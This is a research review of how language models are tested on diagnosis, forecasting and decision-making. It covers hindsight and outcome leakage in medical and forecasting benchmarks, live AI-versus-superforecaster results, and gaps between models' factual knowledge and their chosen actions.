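Even with a perfect simulator, selecting with hindsight would score higher than the best possible questioning. Suppose ten diseases are equally likely and each shows up on a different test. A doctor who can order three tests will find the disease 30% of the time. Otherwise seven diseases remain, and a one-in-seven guess adds another 10%, for a total of 40% that no strategy can beat. A selector who has seen all ten results picks the positive one and is right every time. The doctor therefore scores 60 points lower without having made a mistake.

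The general rule is an inequality:

E[max over π of V(π, r)] ≥ max over π of E[V(π, r)]

Here r stands for the results of all the possible requests, π is a strategy for making a limited number of them, V is 1 if the facts obtained lead to the right diagnosis and 0 if they do not, and E is the average over cases. The left side is the score of a perfect selector, who sees the results and picks the best requests for each case. The right side is the score of a perfect chooser, who has to pick a strategy first. Decision theorists call the difference the expected value of perfect information. For a perfect selector, the gap therefore has two parts:

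hindsight score − foresight score = value of seeing the results + regret

Only the regret measures poor choices, and it is zero in the example. Real cases are easier than the example because the opening complaint makes some diseases much more likely than others, but Ling's 40-point gap still combines the two parts in unknown proportions. Ling acknowledges that the results do not show how much of the gap a realistic strategy could remove.

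The selected facts may also convey the selector's own diagnosis. A model that reads every fact in a case can work out what is wrong with the patient and then pick the facts that support its conclusion. The fresh call that makes the diagnosis then receives a summary shaped by that conclusion. In a case of Valley fever, a fungal infection, the top-ranked fact was a pathology report that described the fungus's characteristic structures. Human reviewers of 100 cases found that only 1% had a selected fact that revealed the answer, but several facts together can point to a diagnosis even if none does alone. One could test this directly by asking the selector for the facts that best support some other diagnosis. If the fresh call often gave that diagnosis, the selection would be passing on a conclusion.

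The choice of cases makes this problem worse. Ling kept only cases that the model had solved when it saw everything, so the selector usually had the right diagnosis to guide it. This restriction makes sense for ruling out a lack of medical knowledge, but it means the 40-point gap does not describe cases in general. If neither condition had solved any of the 139 excluded cases, the gap over all 320 would have been about 23 points.

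### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would compare the model's requests with those of the best strategy that cannot see the results in advance. Nobody knows that strategy for real medical cases, but the margin by which any such questioning method beats the model is a minimum for the model's regret. Ling provides one such comparison, using 200 cases from EviMed, another benchmark. With up to 16 questions, DeepSeek V3.2 was right 23.5% of the time using the benchmark's standard procedure and 38.0% using a stronger one called REFINE. The hindsight selection reached 53.0%. REFINE could not see the answers in advance either, so at least 14.5 of the 29.5 points between the standard procedure and hindsight, about half, were avoidable. REFINE did better partly because it obtained more facts, 9.5 on average against 5.7. This comparison is better evidence of poor choices than the larger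 gap in the main test.

Doctors working under the same limits could provide another reference point. The simulator would have to answer reasonable questions as a patient or laboratory would, and the test would have to include cases that the model cannot solve even with all the evidence. To compare how well the model analyses and chooses with the same information, researchers could stop a consultation halfway, then ask one copy of the model to make the next request and another to criticise several possible requests. They could grade both the choice and the criticism by how much each request helps on average across many similar patients.

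*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this standard by grading decisions on tests, treatment and discharge. The researchers replayed hospital records in stages and asked AI systems to decide at each stage using only the evidence available by then. The graders knew the final diagnosis, which helped them spot easily missed dangers, but they had to judge each decision on the evidence available at that stage. The researchers also instructed the AI judge to accept reasonable alternatives and not to penalise a system for missing a diagnosis before the evidence supported it. Physicians then graded a sample of the runs, and the researchers used those grades to correct the overall rates.

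When AI models were tested on records from a Chinese cardiology department, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable final diagnosis included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential for harm. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs, and 35.2% of those included such a decision. The most common fault was failure to take an urgent action. Gemma-3-27B reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its successful runs more often included potentially harmful decisions. Diagnosing well and deciding well may therefore be separate skills, although a reversal between two systems is weak evidence.

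Asking graders to ignore what they know may not work, since warnings about hindsight bias do not seem to help. Harm is also hard to grade. When ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors, their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was only 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues' AI judge rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the physicians.

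### Hindsight built into the cases

A foresight test can also be too easy if information about the outcome reaches the model before it makes a choice. Most medical benchmarks risk this because they start from records that doctors wrote after they knew the diagnosis. This leakage also affects tests that ask models to forecast past events. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) looked for it in benchmarks built from the records of 27,489 emergency admissions at a US hospital.

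Zhu and colleagues first examined the simulators that invent results for tests the real patient never had. Benchmark designers worry that these programs will leak the final diagnosis, which they are often given. The researchers trained statistical models to predict the diagnosis from real laboratory results, then applied them to simulated ones. Giving a simulator the diagnosis raised accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, and results simulated by general-purpose language models were much less informative than real ones. These findings cover only laboratory results, and a simulated scan report could reveal far more about the diagnosis. There was also an exception among 175 cases where laboratory results usually settle the diagnosis. In those cases, an agent did 4.0 points better when its simulator was given the later record and the diagnosis than when it was given only the patient's sex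 and main complaint. The researchers chose this subset after the main tests, so the finding needs repeating.

The description of the patient mattered much more. Four open models chose among 50 groups of diagnoses for the same 1,053 patients. They were right 25.4% of the time with a description reconstructed from what the hospital knew when the patient arrived, 39.7% with a summary of the kind used in benchmarks, and 45.3% with the history from the discharge summary. In a repeat with other patients, the gains over the arrival description were 11.1 and 18.1 points. Deleting the names of diagnoses did not reduce the advantage. The remaining text still contained strong clues, such as "melena" (black stools caused by bleeding in the gut).

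Zhu and colleagues call these gains an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, because the reconstruction lacked the account of the illness that a doctor would take on arrival. The database has no such notes from that moment, when a patient may well have mentioned black stools. Six agents that could order examinations also scored higher with the benchmark summary, by 7.2 points on average, but their ranking barely changed. Such leakage may therefore distort claims about how well models diagnose more than it distorts comparisons between them. If the opening complaints in Ling's cases contain similar clues, they raise the foresight scores and make the gap look smaller than it is. The selector's access to the results has the opposite effect on the gap.

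Other researchers have openly given models information about what happened later to see how it affects their judgment. Zhu and colleagues cite Matsuura and colleagues (2026) on hindsight bias in models that see a patient's future data, and Ling cites the same work as evidence that such data can alter a model's later judgments. The same issue arises in legal and moral judgment, since a court usually knows how things turned out. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. A hindsight effect when a model judges someone else's conduct is a fault in post-hoc analysis. It would make the model's judgments about who should have known better less reliable, but would not show that the model itself chooses badly.

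### Changing a judgment as the patient changes

A model that follows a patient over time also has to deal with its own earlier judgments. Ling's design avoided this difficulty by making each diagnosis in a fresh call that did not include the previous one. Zeng and Zhang (2026) studied the difficulty directly in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*. They used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At up to four points in the first day, a model estimated the chance that the patient would need one within 24 hours, once from the current data alone and once when also given its previous estimate.

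Showing the model its earlier estimate made the new one less accurate in 46.2% of comparisons and more accurate in 30.3%. To measure the earlier estimate's influence, the researchers kept the patient's data fixed and made up the previous estimate. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 percentage points on average. Some influence is reasonable, since an earlier estimate may reflect evidence the model is no longer shown. But the loss of accuracy was measured with the model's real earlier estimates, so the model was giving them too much weight or using them badly.

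The model also responded more to bad news than to good. With the earlier estimate fixed, strong evidence that breathing had worsened raised the estimated risk by 45.2 points, while matching evidence of improvement lowered it by 25.6. Part of the difference could be because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall. After adjusting for that, Zeng and Zhang still found a stronger response to worsening when the evidence was moderate or strong, but not when it was slight. Such a model could be slow to recommend less treatment for a patient who is recovering.

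The main model in these experiments, Qwen3-8B, is small and did poorly at the task. Given one patient who would soon need a ventilator and one who would not, it rated the first as higher risk only about 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also made larger errors on average when they saw their earlier estimates, but stronger models may behave differently. Warning Qwen3-8B that its previous estimate might be wrong or out of date reduced that estimate's pull on the new one by only 1.3 points and slightly increased its average error. Most of the added error disappeared under a rule that kept the new estimate only when clear changes in the patient's breathing supported the revision, and otherwise used the estimate made without the earlier one. However, under that rule the model used its earlier judgment in only 5.6% of the later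 assessments.

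## Forecasting tests: past events and live questions

In the medical tests, a doctor had already diagnosed each patient, so the wording of the case could hint at the diagnosis. Questions about the future avoid this problem because the outcome does not exist yet. They also need no simulated patient or panel of graders, since researchers can wait and compare the model's probability with what happens.

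A forecast is only one part of a decision, which also requires thinking of the options and judging how much each result would be worth. But an option's expected value depends on how likely its results are, so a model that gets the probabilities wrong will often choose badly.

### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores as follows:

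event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

A single score depends heavily on luck. Suppose the evidence available at the time justified a probability of q, and the forecaster said p. Then:

expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the forecast's regret in Brier points, and it is zero if the forecaster says q. The rest is uncertainty that nobody could have removed at the time. If q is 70%, a forecaster who says 90% can expect a score of 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, the same as someone who answers 50% to every question. The best forecaster, who says 70%, can still expect 0.21. A model that already knows the outcome can score 0 on the same question without any skill at forecasting.

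A live test asks about events that have not happened yet. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this the gold standard, but the answers can take months or years to arrive. Many researchers therefore use backtests, which ask about past events and try to limit the model to what people could have known at an earlier date. Later information can still leak in through the training data, the search results or the choice of questions.

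### How the outcome gets into a backtest

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data supposedly end. Developers publish it to warn users about outdated answers, but Paleka and colleagues argue that it guarantees very little. GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023. When they asked it for the date of Joe Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping that year, its answer was that there was no public record of one. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a November visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit, because its training data cannot include anything later.

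Many forecasting systems also search the web. In a backtest, researchers often set the search engine to return only pages from before a certain date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this filter on 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They set Google's cutoff to the day each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about later events. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained strong evidence from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. The model's ratings matched those of human annotators 76% of the time, and most disagreements were small.

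The filters let through pages that contain later information. For a question about North Korean missile tests, the search returned a database that went online in 2017 but that its owners kept updating through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose list of related stories included one reporting a launch in December 2023. Another page gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal the answer by omission. For a 2021 question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search found a timeline of their conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war.

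The order of search results can also leak later information, even when every page is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently in the results. The search engine had probably learned to associate the city with the institute during the pandemic.

To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues gave an open model, gpt-oss-120b, different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025.

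| Pages the model received | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages with strong evidence or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages with the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The clean pages hardly helped, and the model did little better than someone answering 50% every time. The pages that leaked the answer cut its error score by more than half. Leaks would probably improve scores less in an ordinary backtest, because Google had found a page with the answer to every question here, and the model did not have to pick the leaking pages out from dozens of clean ones.

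Even a model with no search tool and no memory of an event can sometimes infer the answer from the fact that the question is in the test. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller can already grade the answer, it must be yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2040. In the same way, a model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can work out that Queen Elizabeth did not live to be 100, because she would not have reached that age until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason. Researchers can avoid the problem by using a question only if they could have confirmed either answer by the date of the test.

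Questions that researchers write from later news reports have another weakness. They can hint at their answers, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One set included a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand. Even simple classifiers used such clues to answer more than 80% of that set's yes-or-no questions correctly.

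### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The training data of recent models cover most of the past events that researchers would like to test them on. One response is to tell the model to answer as if it were still some earlier date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 questions. The researchers told the models to use nothing from after 1 January 2023. All nine could have learned the answers to 201 questions in training, and none could have learned the other 276. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets.

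The instruction closed only 48% of the gap, leaving 52%. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for geopolitical ones, perhaps because wars and elections get so much coverage. The older questions were not much easier. Human forecasters on Metaculus had scored 0.232 on them and 0.243 on the newer ones, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. (The 0.11 is probably the models' score without the instruction, since the gaps that remained with it were much smaller than 0.13.)

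Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions from after both models' training data ended, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

Reading a model's reasoning did not reliably expose the leakage. When all nine models reasoned step by step, the three specially trained in reasoning had a larger remaining gap (0.097) than the other six (0.067). Yet 98.8% of the three models' written arguments contained no detectable reference to anything after the date. Some of these arguments were probably post-hoc analyses written as forecasts.

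The leak was sometimes obvious, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023. It gave a probability of 100% and cited ratifications by Turkey and Hungary from after the question's cutoff date. The model could not have remembered the outcome when it was asked whether any country would sign the Artemis Accords, a space agreement, in June 2025. It gave 67%, based on a rate of about one signing a month, and no country signed. Neither answer is strong evidence about the model's forecasting skill, because the first drew on later information and a sensible forecast of 67% will be wrong a third of the time.

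Some instructions suppress remembered answers without producing useful forecasts. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked older models for the share prices of large technology companies a year after a stated date. They counted an answer within 3% of the true price as leakage if the model could recall that price when asked directly. GPT-4o's leakage rate was 86.6% when it was told only the date, and 7.2% when it was also told not to use later information. But the average distance between its answers and human analysts' forecasts rose from about $72 to $491, so it seems to have replaced remembered prices with very bad guesses. The instruction did not help on another task, listing notable research papers published before a given date, where GPT-4o's leakage rate went from 82% to 86%.

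Another possible safeguard is to ask the model which outcomes it knows and drop those from the test. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using 2,226 facts about the American economy, share prices and interest rates. On the facts that a model could not get right by repeating last month's value, GPT-5 picked the correct answer 76% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing. Yet it claimed to know only 38% of the full set, and it correctly answered 61% of the facts it said it did not know, which is the reverse of the knowing-doing gap. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021 and then gave the correct figure, $55.51.

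When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to predict each figure as of the month before, the instruction changed almost nothing except how the model described its answers. It claimed to know the answer 1% of the time, down from 39%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%.

GPT-5's denials may have been partly right. It only had to recognise the price among four options, and models often recognise facts that they cannot produce, as Davidson and colleagues found with basketball scores. GPT-5 may have had only a faint memory of the price, but that would damage a backtest nearly as much as a clear one.

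### Correcting for leakage

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, explain why. Suppose the leaked information moves a forecast some fraction w of the way from what the model would honestly have said towards the true outcome. The remaining error is then 1 − w times as large, and because the Brier score squares the error:

leaked score = (1 − w)² × honest score

If an honest forecast gave an event a 40% chance and the event happened, the forecast's score is 0.36. If a memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. Moving halfway therefore gives 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer. The formula also implies that leakage helps most when an honest forecast would have been badly wrong.

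The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check can indicate leakage where there is none. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four still did significantly better on earlier questions than on later ones, by up to 0.061 points relative to the crowd's forecasts. Models know more about the background to events near their cutoff, and that knowledge goes out of date.

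Some of the gap that Li and colleagues found may have the same cause, since the models knew the background to the older events as well as the outcomes. That affects what the gap measures, but the instruction still failed, because a model that is supposed to know nothing after January 2023 should not use either.

Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to separate leakage from this fading of knowledge. One is to look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, on the assumption that honest performance declines gradually. The other uses a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes but whose knowledge fades at the same rate:

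inflation = target model's loss of accuracy across the cutoff − control model's loss

If the target gets worse by 0.08 and the control by 0.05, the estimate of leakage is 0.03. A poorly matched control makes this estimate wrong. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5 as a control, the estimate rose to 0.055 for a model that showed no significant leakage with a better-matched control.

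Researchers tested the approach by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but they removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. Only the copy that had read the outcomes showed a clear jump. Among current models, GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, although only 60 questions came before the cutoff. A separate comparison with other companies' models found a smaller jump of 0.034, which could be due to chance. Most other models showed no significant leakage, but the tests could easily miss an effect of 0.05, so passing them does not prove that a backtest is free of leakage.

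### Replaying the past from a frozen archive

Leakage through search is easier to prevent than leakage through memory. In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) replaced the live web with a fixed archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Searches of the archive return only items time-stamped before a chosen moment. They then replayed 216 resolved markets from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, and asked nine small open models to forecast with and without the archive.

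The archive improved the Brier scores of eight models. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative gain, from 0.234 to 0.179. But the archive made forecasts worse on entertainment, where most markets asked whether a certain song would top the Billboard chart. Most songs don't, and models without the archive usually predicted no. Models that searched the archive found enthusiasm from fans and treated it as evidence. A search that leaked later information could have hidden this forecasting failure by returning the chart itself.

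The archive doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Ye and colleagues avoided that problem by using models older than the markets, but this means many newer models can't be tested on the same questions. The choice of markets also reintroduced hindsight. The researchers kept only those where, according to a language model, earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that eventually won. Nobody could have picked those markets in advance, so the archive probably looks more useful in this test than it would be in live forecasting. The main results also don't compare the models with the market price, which would show whether the models added anything to what bettors already knew.

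### Live results in 2026

Several papers have claimed that models beat superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Those papers relied on backtests, and *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of 11 analyses, does not consider their results conclusive. Live tests now provide much stronger evidence that the best AI systems are about as good as top human forecasters.

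In the longest comparison, Metaculus pits a team of AI systems, or bots, against a team of professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores over six seasons. A score of 0 means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score |
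|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result, published on 1 December, is effectively a tie (p = 0.935). The best individual people kept a small lead, and four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in another Metaculus contest, the Summer Cup, a bot was in first place on 20 August and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that models could not compete with the best people.

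ForecastBench, another live test, takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of economic and other statistics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in an earlier round the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. That 0.02 difference is smaller than the leakage that Zhang and Stadie's tests could miss, so a backtest could not have shown which forecast better. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that the leading one, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions.

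The superforecasters in that comparison made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems answering newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this measures improving AI systems against a human baseline that stays fixed. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the institute also acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus tie does not depend on this adjustment.

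A good score on ForecastBench's market questions is weak evidence of independent judgment, because forecasters receive the market price with each question and most would have done better by copying it. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August scored worse than that price. After a correction for the number of tests, none had clearly beaten it. The questions from databases have no market price to copy, and in early results, 17 submissions had ranked above superforecasters on them by July.

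The leading systems are mostly specialised ones that add search and several rounds of analysis to a language model. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind these systems and would match top human forecasters by the end of the year.

Alexander also points out that it is still unclear how well AI systems make conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Decisions depend on such forecasts. The agent with a file to convert needs to estimate how likely tool A and tool B each are to work if it picks them, but it will usually see the result of only one. A live test can grade only the forecast for the option someone chose, because the other option has no outcome to compare with the forecast.

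### Forecasts and explanations of the same events

None of these studies scores both a model's forecasts of a set of events and the same model's later explanations of them. The backtests show that knowing the outcome improves a forecast, but that would be true however well the model explains events, so inflated backtest scores are not evidence that good explainers forecast badly. The live results count against a general claim that AI systems are poor at foresight, but they do not show whether the models that explain events best also predict them best.

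ForecastBench already stores forecasts that models made in real time, which would supply the forecasting half of such a study. Researchers could give the same versions of those models a factual account of what happened, then ask why it happened and what a forecaster should have noticed beforehand. The study could test for a dissociation by checking whether models that gave better explanations also made better forecasts on the same questions. It could not measure a level gap directly, because subtracting a Brier score from an explanation grade would be meaningless. Grading the explanations would be the hard part, since experts often disagree about why an election or a market went the way it did.

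## Tests that ask for the facts and the action in the same situation

Some researchers have asked models both what is true in a situation and what should be done next, which none of the forecasting studies did. A model that gets the facts right but still acts wrongly has a knowing-doing gap.

These tests measure what a model knows when it chooses, not how well it explains the outcome afterwards, so a knowing-doing gap does not by itself show that good explainers decide badly. But the gap does make a good post-mortem weaker evidence of how the model would act. If a model writes that an agent should have checked the account balance before paying, readers may assume that the model would have checked it. That assumption is safe only if models usually act on what they can state.

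### Working out the right move and making another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap with a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in decision research. A model chooses among several buttons, each of which gives random rewards around its own fixed average, which the model does not know. It has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. Pressing the button with the best record so far is a safe choice, but an untried button might be better.

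The UCB rule (short for "upper confidence bound") handles this trade-off by giving every button a score and pressing the one with the highest:

UCB score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of presses of that button. The second term is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as n grows. It is infinite for an unpressed button, so the rule tries every button once before it repeats any.

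Schmied and colleagues told the open model Gemma2 27B to write down the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. In one example, the model had pressed the blue button four times, for an average of 0.49, and the green button seven times, for an average of 0.79. The correct scores are about 1.58 for blue, 1.62 for green and infinity for every untried button. The model miscalculated, but it wrote that the untried buttons had infinite scores and high priority. It then wrote that green was the highest and pressed it.

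The researchers counted the model's working as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button, even if the numbers were inexact. They called a press optimal if it went to the button with the highest true score, and greedy if it went only to the best of the buttons already tried. Over 64 games, the working was correct 89% of the time. When it was correct, the model still made the greedy choice in 58% of cases and the optimal one in 21%. (Other parts of the paper give 87% for correct working and 64% for greedy choices.)

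By these definitions, a press can be greedy only while some button is still untried, because after that the best tried button is also the best button overall. So most of the measured gap comes from the model repeating one mistake many times within a game. It keeps pressing a familiar button when its own calculations rank an untried one first. When the researchers made the models try every button once at the start, the 27B model performed almost as well as the UCB rule. It could use information about the buttons well, but did too little to collect it on its own.

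Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma2 with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat reasoning and actions that earned high rewards. Training lowered both versions' total regret over the 50 presses, and the 2B version tried more buttons. An extra reward for pressing new buttons raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%. Training on examples of the UCB rule worked even better, bringing regret close to the rule's own. These results show that small models can learn to make better choices. They are only indirect evidence that training closes the gap between working and action, because the researchers measured that gap in the 27B model but trained the smaller ones.

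### Errors after a correct reading

Gemma2 is old and small by the standards of late 2026. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested 18 newer systems on 19,663 situations from household simulations, text games, customer service, tool use, web browsing and coding. Seventeen were fast systems that pick an action from a list without writing reasoning, and the other, GPT-6.1, reasons first. For each situation, the researchers asked the system what to do next and asked it a few factual questions, such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was carrying. The system could not see its answer to one question when it answered another.

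The six most accurate systems made between 73% and 85% of their errors in situations where they had answered every factual question correctly. They got all the facts right in most situations, so most of their errors would fall there even if knowing the facts made no difference. These percentages alone therefore don't show how much knowing the facts matters. The table gives the figures for GPT-6.1 and four of the fast systems.

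| System | Situations with all facts right | Share of errors made there | Correct action, all facts right | Correct action, some fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 89.5% | 70.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.8% | 80.9% | 82.8% | 67.8% |
| Eikos-27B | 85.0% | 77.7% | 81.3% | 69.5% |
| Jev | 83.3% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 61.9% |
| Kev-9B | 60.0% | 49.2% | 69.3% | 52.5% |

GPT-6.1 had all the facts right in about 94% of situations, and 85% of its errors occurred in those situations. It acted wrongly in 10.5% of them and in 29.9% of the others, so its error rate was about a third as high when it had read the situation correctly. If knowing the facts made no difference, the share of errors made with the facts right would be about the same as the share of situations read correctly. In every row, it is 7 to 11 percentage points lower. Li and colleagues stress that more accurate systems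 make a larger share of their errors after reading correctly. Much of that trend probably arises because those systems read more situations correctly.

Systems that get more facts right also tend to choose better actions, but within a single system, getting all the facts right in a situation only weakly predicts acting correctly in it. That correlation is about 0.14 for GPT-6.1 and 0.15 for Jev. Across the 15 systems that chose correctly more than half the time, the correlation between factual accuracy and correct action is about 0.82, perhaps because some systems are more capable overall. GPT-6.1 did best on both, so someone who could test only factual answers would still pick the system that makes the best choices. The clearest exception to the pattern across systems is Torchcast-27B, which ranked second among the 17 fast systems on facts and eleventh on actions.

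The gap also comes partly from how the answer key defines a wrong action. In three simulators, the researchers could calculate how much each wrong action lengthened the shortest route to the goal. When GPT-6.1 read the situation correctly but chose a "wrong" action, that action was just as good as the official answer 34% of the time in the household simulator, 64% in a grid world and 96% in a cooking game. In customer service, GPT-6.1 often replied to the customer when the correct answer was to make a change the customer had just confirmed. This counts as an error, although some companies might prefer the caution.

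The answer key cannot explain everything, though. In one test, the researchers changed a single field in a customer's record so that the company's policy required a different action. Jev, Clef, Gemma and Qwen3.8-27B, all strong fast systems, answered every factual question about the edited records correctly. Yet in 83 matched cases, they changed their action only 22% to 57% of the time, depending on the system.

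### A prediction that does not affect the choice

The strongest evidence that a model can have information without using it comes from Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option on a list and writes no reasoning. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had it play 210 small games in which two players choose at the same time and a table shows each player's payoffs. In one game, two of Jev's three options had the following payoffs.

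| Jev's option | Opponent plays X | Opponent plays Y | Opponent plays Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 54 | 2 | 83 | 46.3 |
| C | 86 | 85 | 62 | 77.7 |

The opponent earns the most from Z whatever Jev does, so a rational opponent will play Z. Jev's best reply is B, which earns it 83, while its third option would earn only 12. But Jev gave C a probability of 79% and B only 13%, as if the opponent were choosing at random. When the researchers told Jev that the opponent would play Z, the probability of B rose to 96%.

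Yang and colleagues tested Jev on 90 games of this misleading kind, where the option with the highest average payoff is wrong, and showed each game with the options in three different orders. Jev chose correctly 33% of the time, no better than guessing. When asked separately to predict the opponent's move, it was right 90% of the time. Its own choice was correct in 32% of the decisions where this prediction was right and in 35% of those where it was wrong, so a correct prediction did not make a correct choice more likely.

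This comes close to a dissociation between knowledge and choice within one model. However, Jev's predictions were so rarely wrong that the 35% rests on only about 26 decisions, and the true figure could plausibly be from 19% to 54%. The predictions may also involve less strategic thinking than their accuracy suggests. In 216 of its 244 correct predictions, Jev picked the move with the highest average payoff for the opponent. This shortcut usually gave the right answer for the opponent's move, although it misled Jev about its own.

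The researchers then split the task in two. They asked Jev to predict the opponent's move, added its answer to the description of the game, and then asked it to choose its own move. Accuracy rose from 33% to 94%. When the prediction was wrong, Jev still chose the best reply to it in 24 of 26 cases. It could predict a move and reply to one, but not do both in a single step. When the researchers only told it to rule out moves the opponent would never make, its accuracy was just 37% to 38%, because it had nowhere to write down its reasoning. The study tested only this model, so other systems that answer without reasoning may behave differently.

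### Why correct facts do not lead to the right action

A model that answers every factual question correctly and still acts wrongly may have failed to combine the facts. To isolate this failure, Li and colleagues built 1,200 situations, each with four relevant facts, four irrelevant ones, and a list of rules. The model was told to apply the first rule whose condition held. Jev answered the factual questions almost perfectly. It chose the right action every time when given only a list of the facts, and 79.1% of the time when it had to find them in a record of past events.

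Adding the four relevant facts to the end of the record raised Jev's accuracy to 97.4%. Adding four irrelevant facts in the same format lowered it to 75.1%, so the gain did not come from the extra text. Adding Jev's own answers to the factual questions instead raised its accuracy to 96.8%. A short program that applied the rules to those answers was right 99.6% of the time. Jev could find the necessary facts when asked for them and could apply the rules when given the facts, but it could not reliably do both at once. Gemma-4-31B, which also answered without reasoning, was right 99.1% of the time from the record alone, so not all fast systems have this weakness.

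Models sometimes choose an action because of a striking but irrelevant detail. Clef often acted on true facts that none of the rules mentioned, and removing those facts raised its accuracy by 33 points, to 92.4%. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in household tasks, where Jev preferred actions that named an object or place in its instructions. When told to put a clean butterknife in a drawer, it carried a dirty knife straight to the drawer instead of going to the sink. On intermediate steps that required going somewhere, Jev was right 99% of the time when such a preference favored the correct action and 36% of the time when it didn't. Yet Jev also picked the correct answer to 99% of trick questions designed to include a tempting wrong answer. It could check each listed answer against the question there, but in the knife task it had to recognize that the knife needed washing first.

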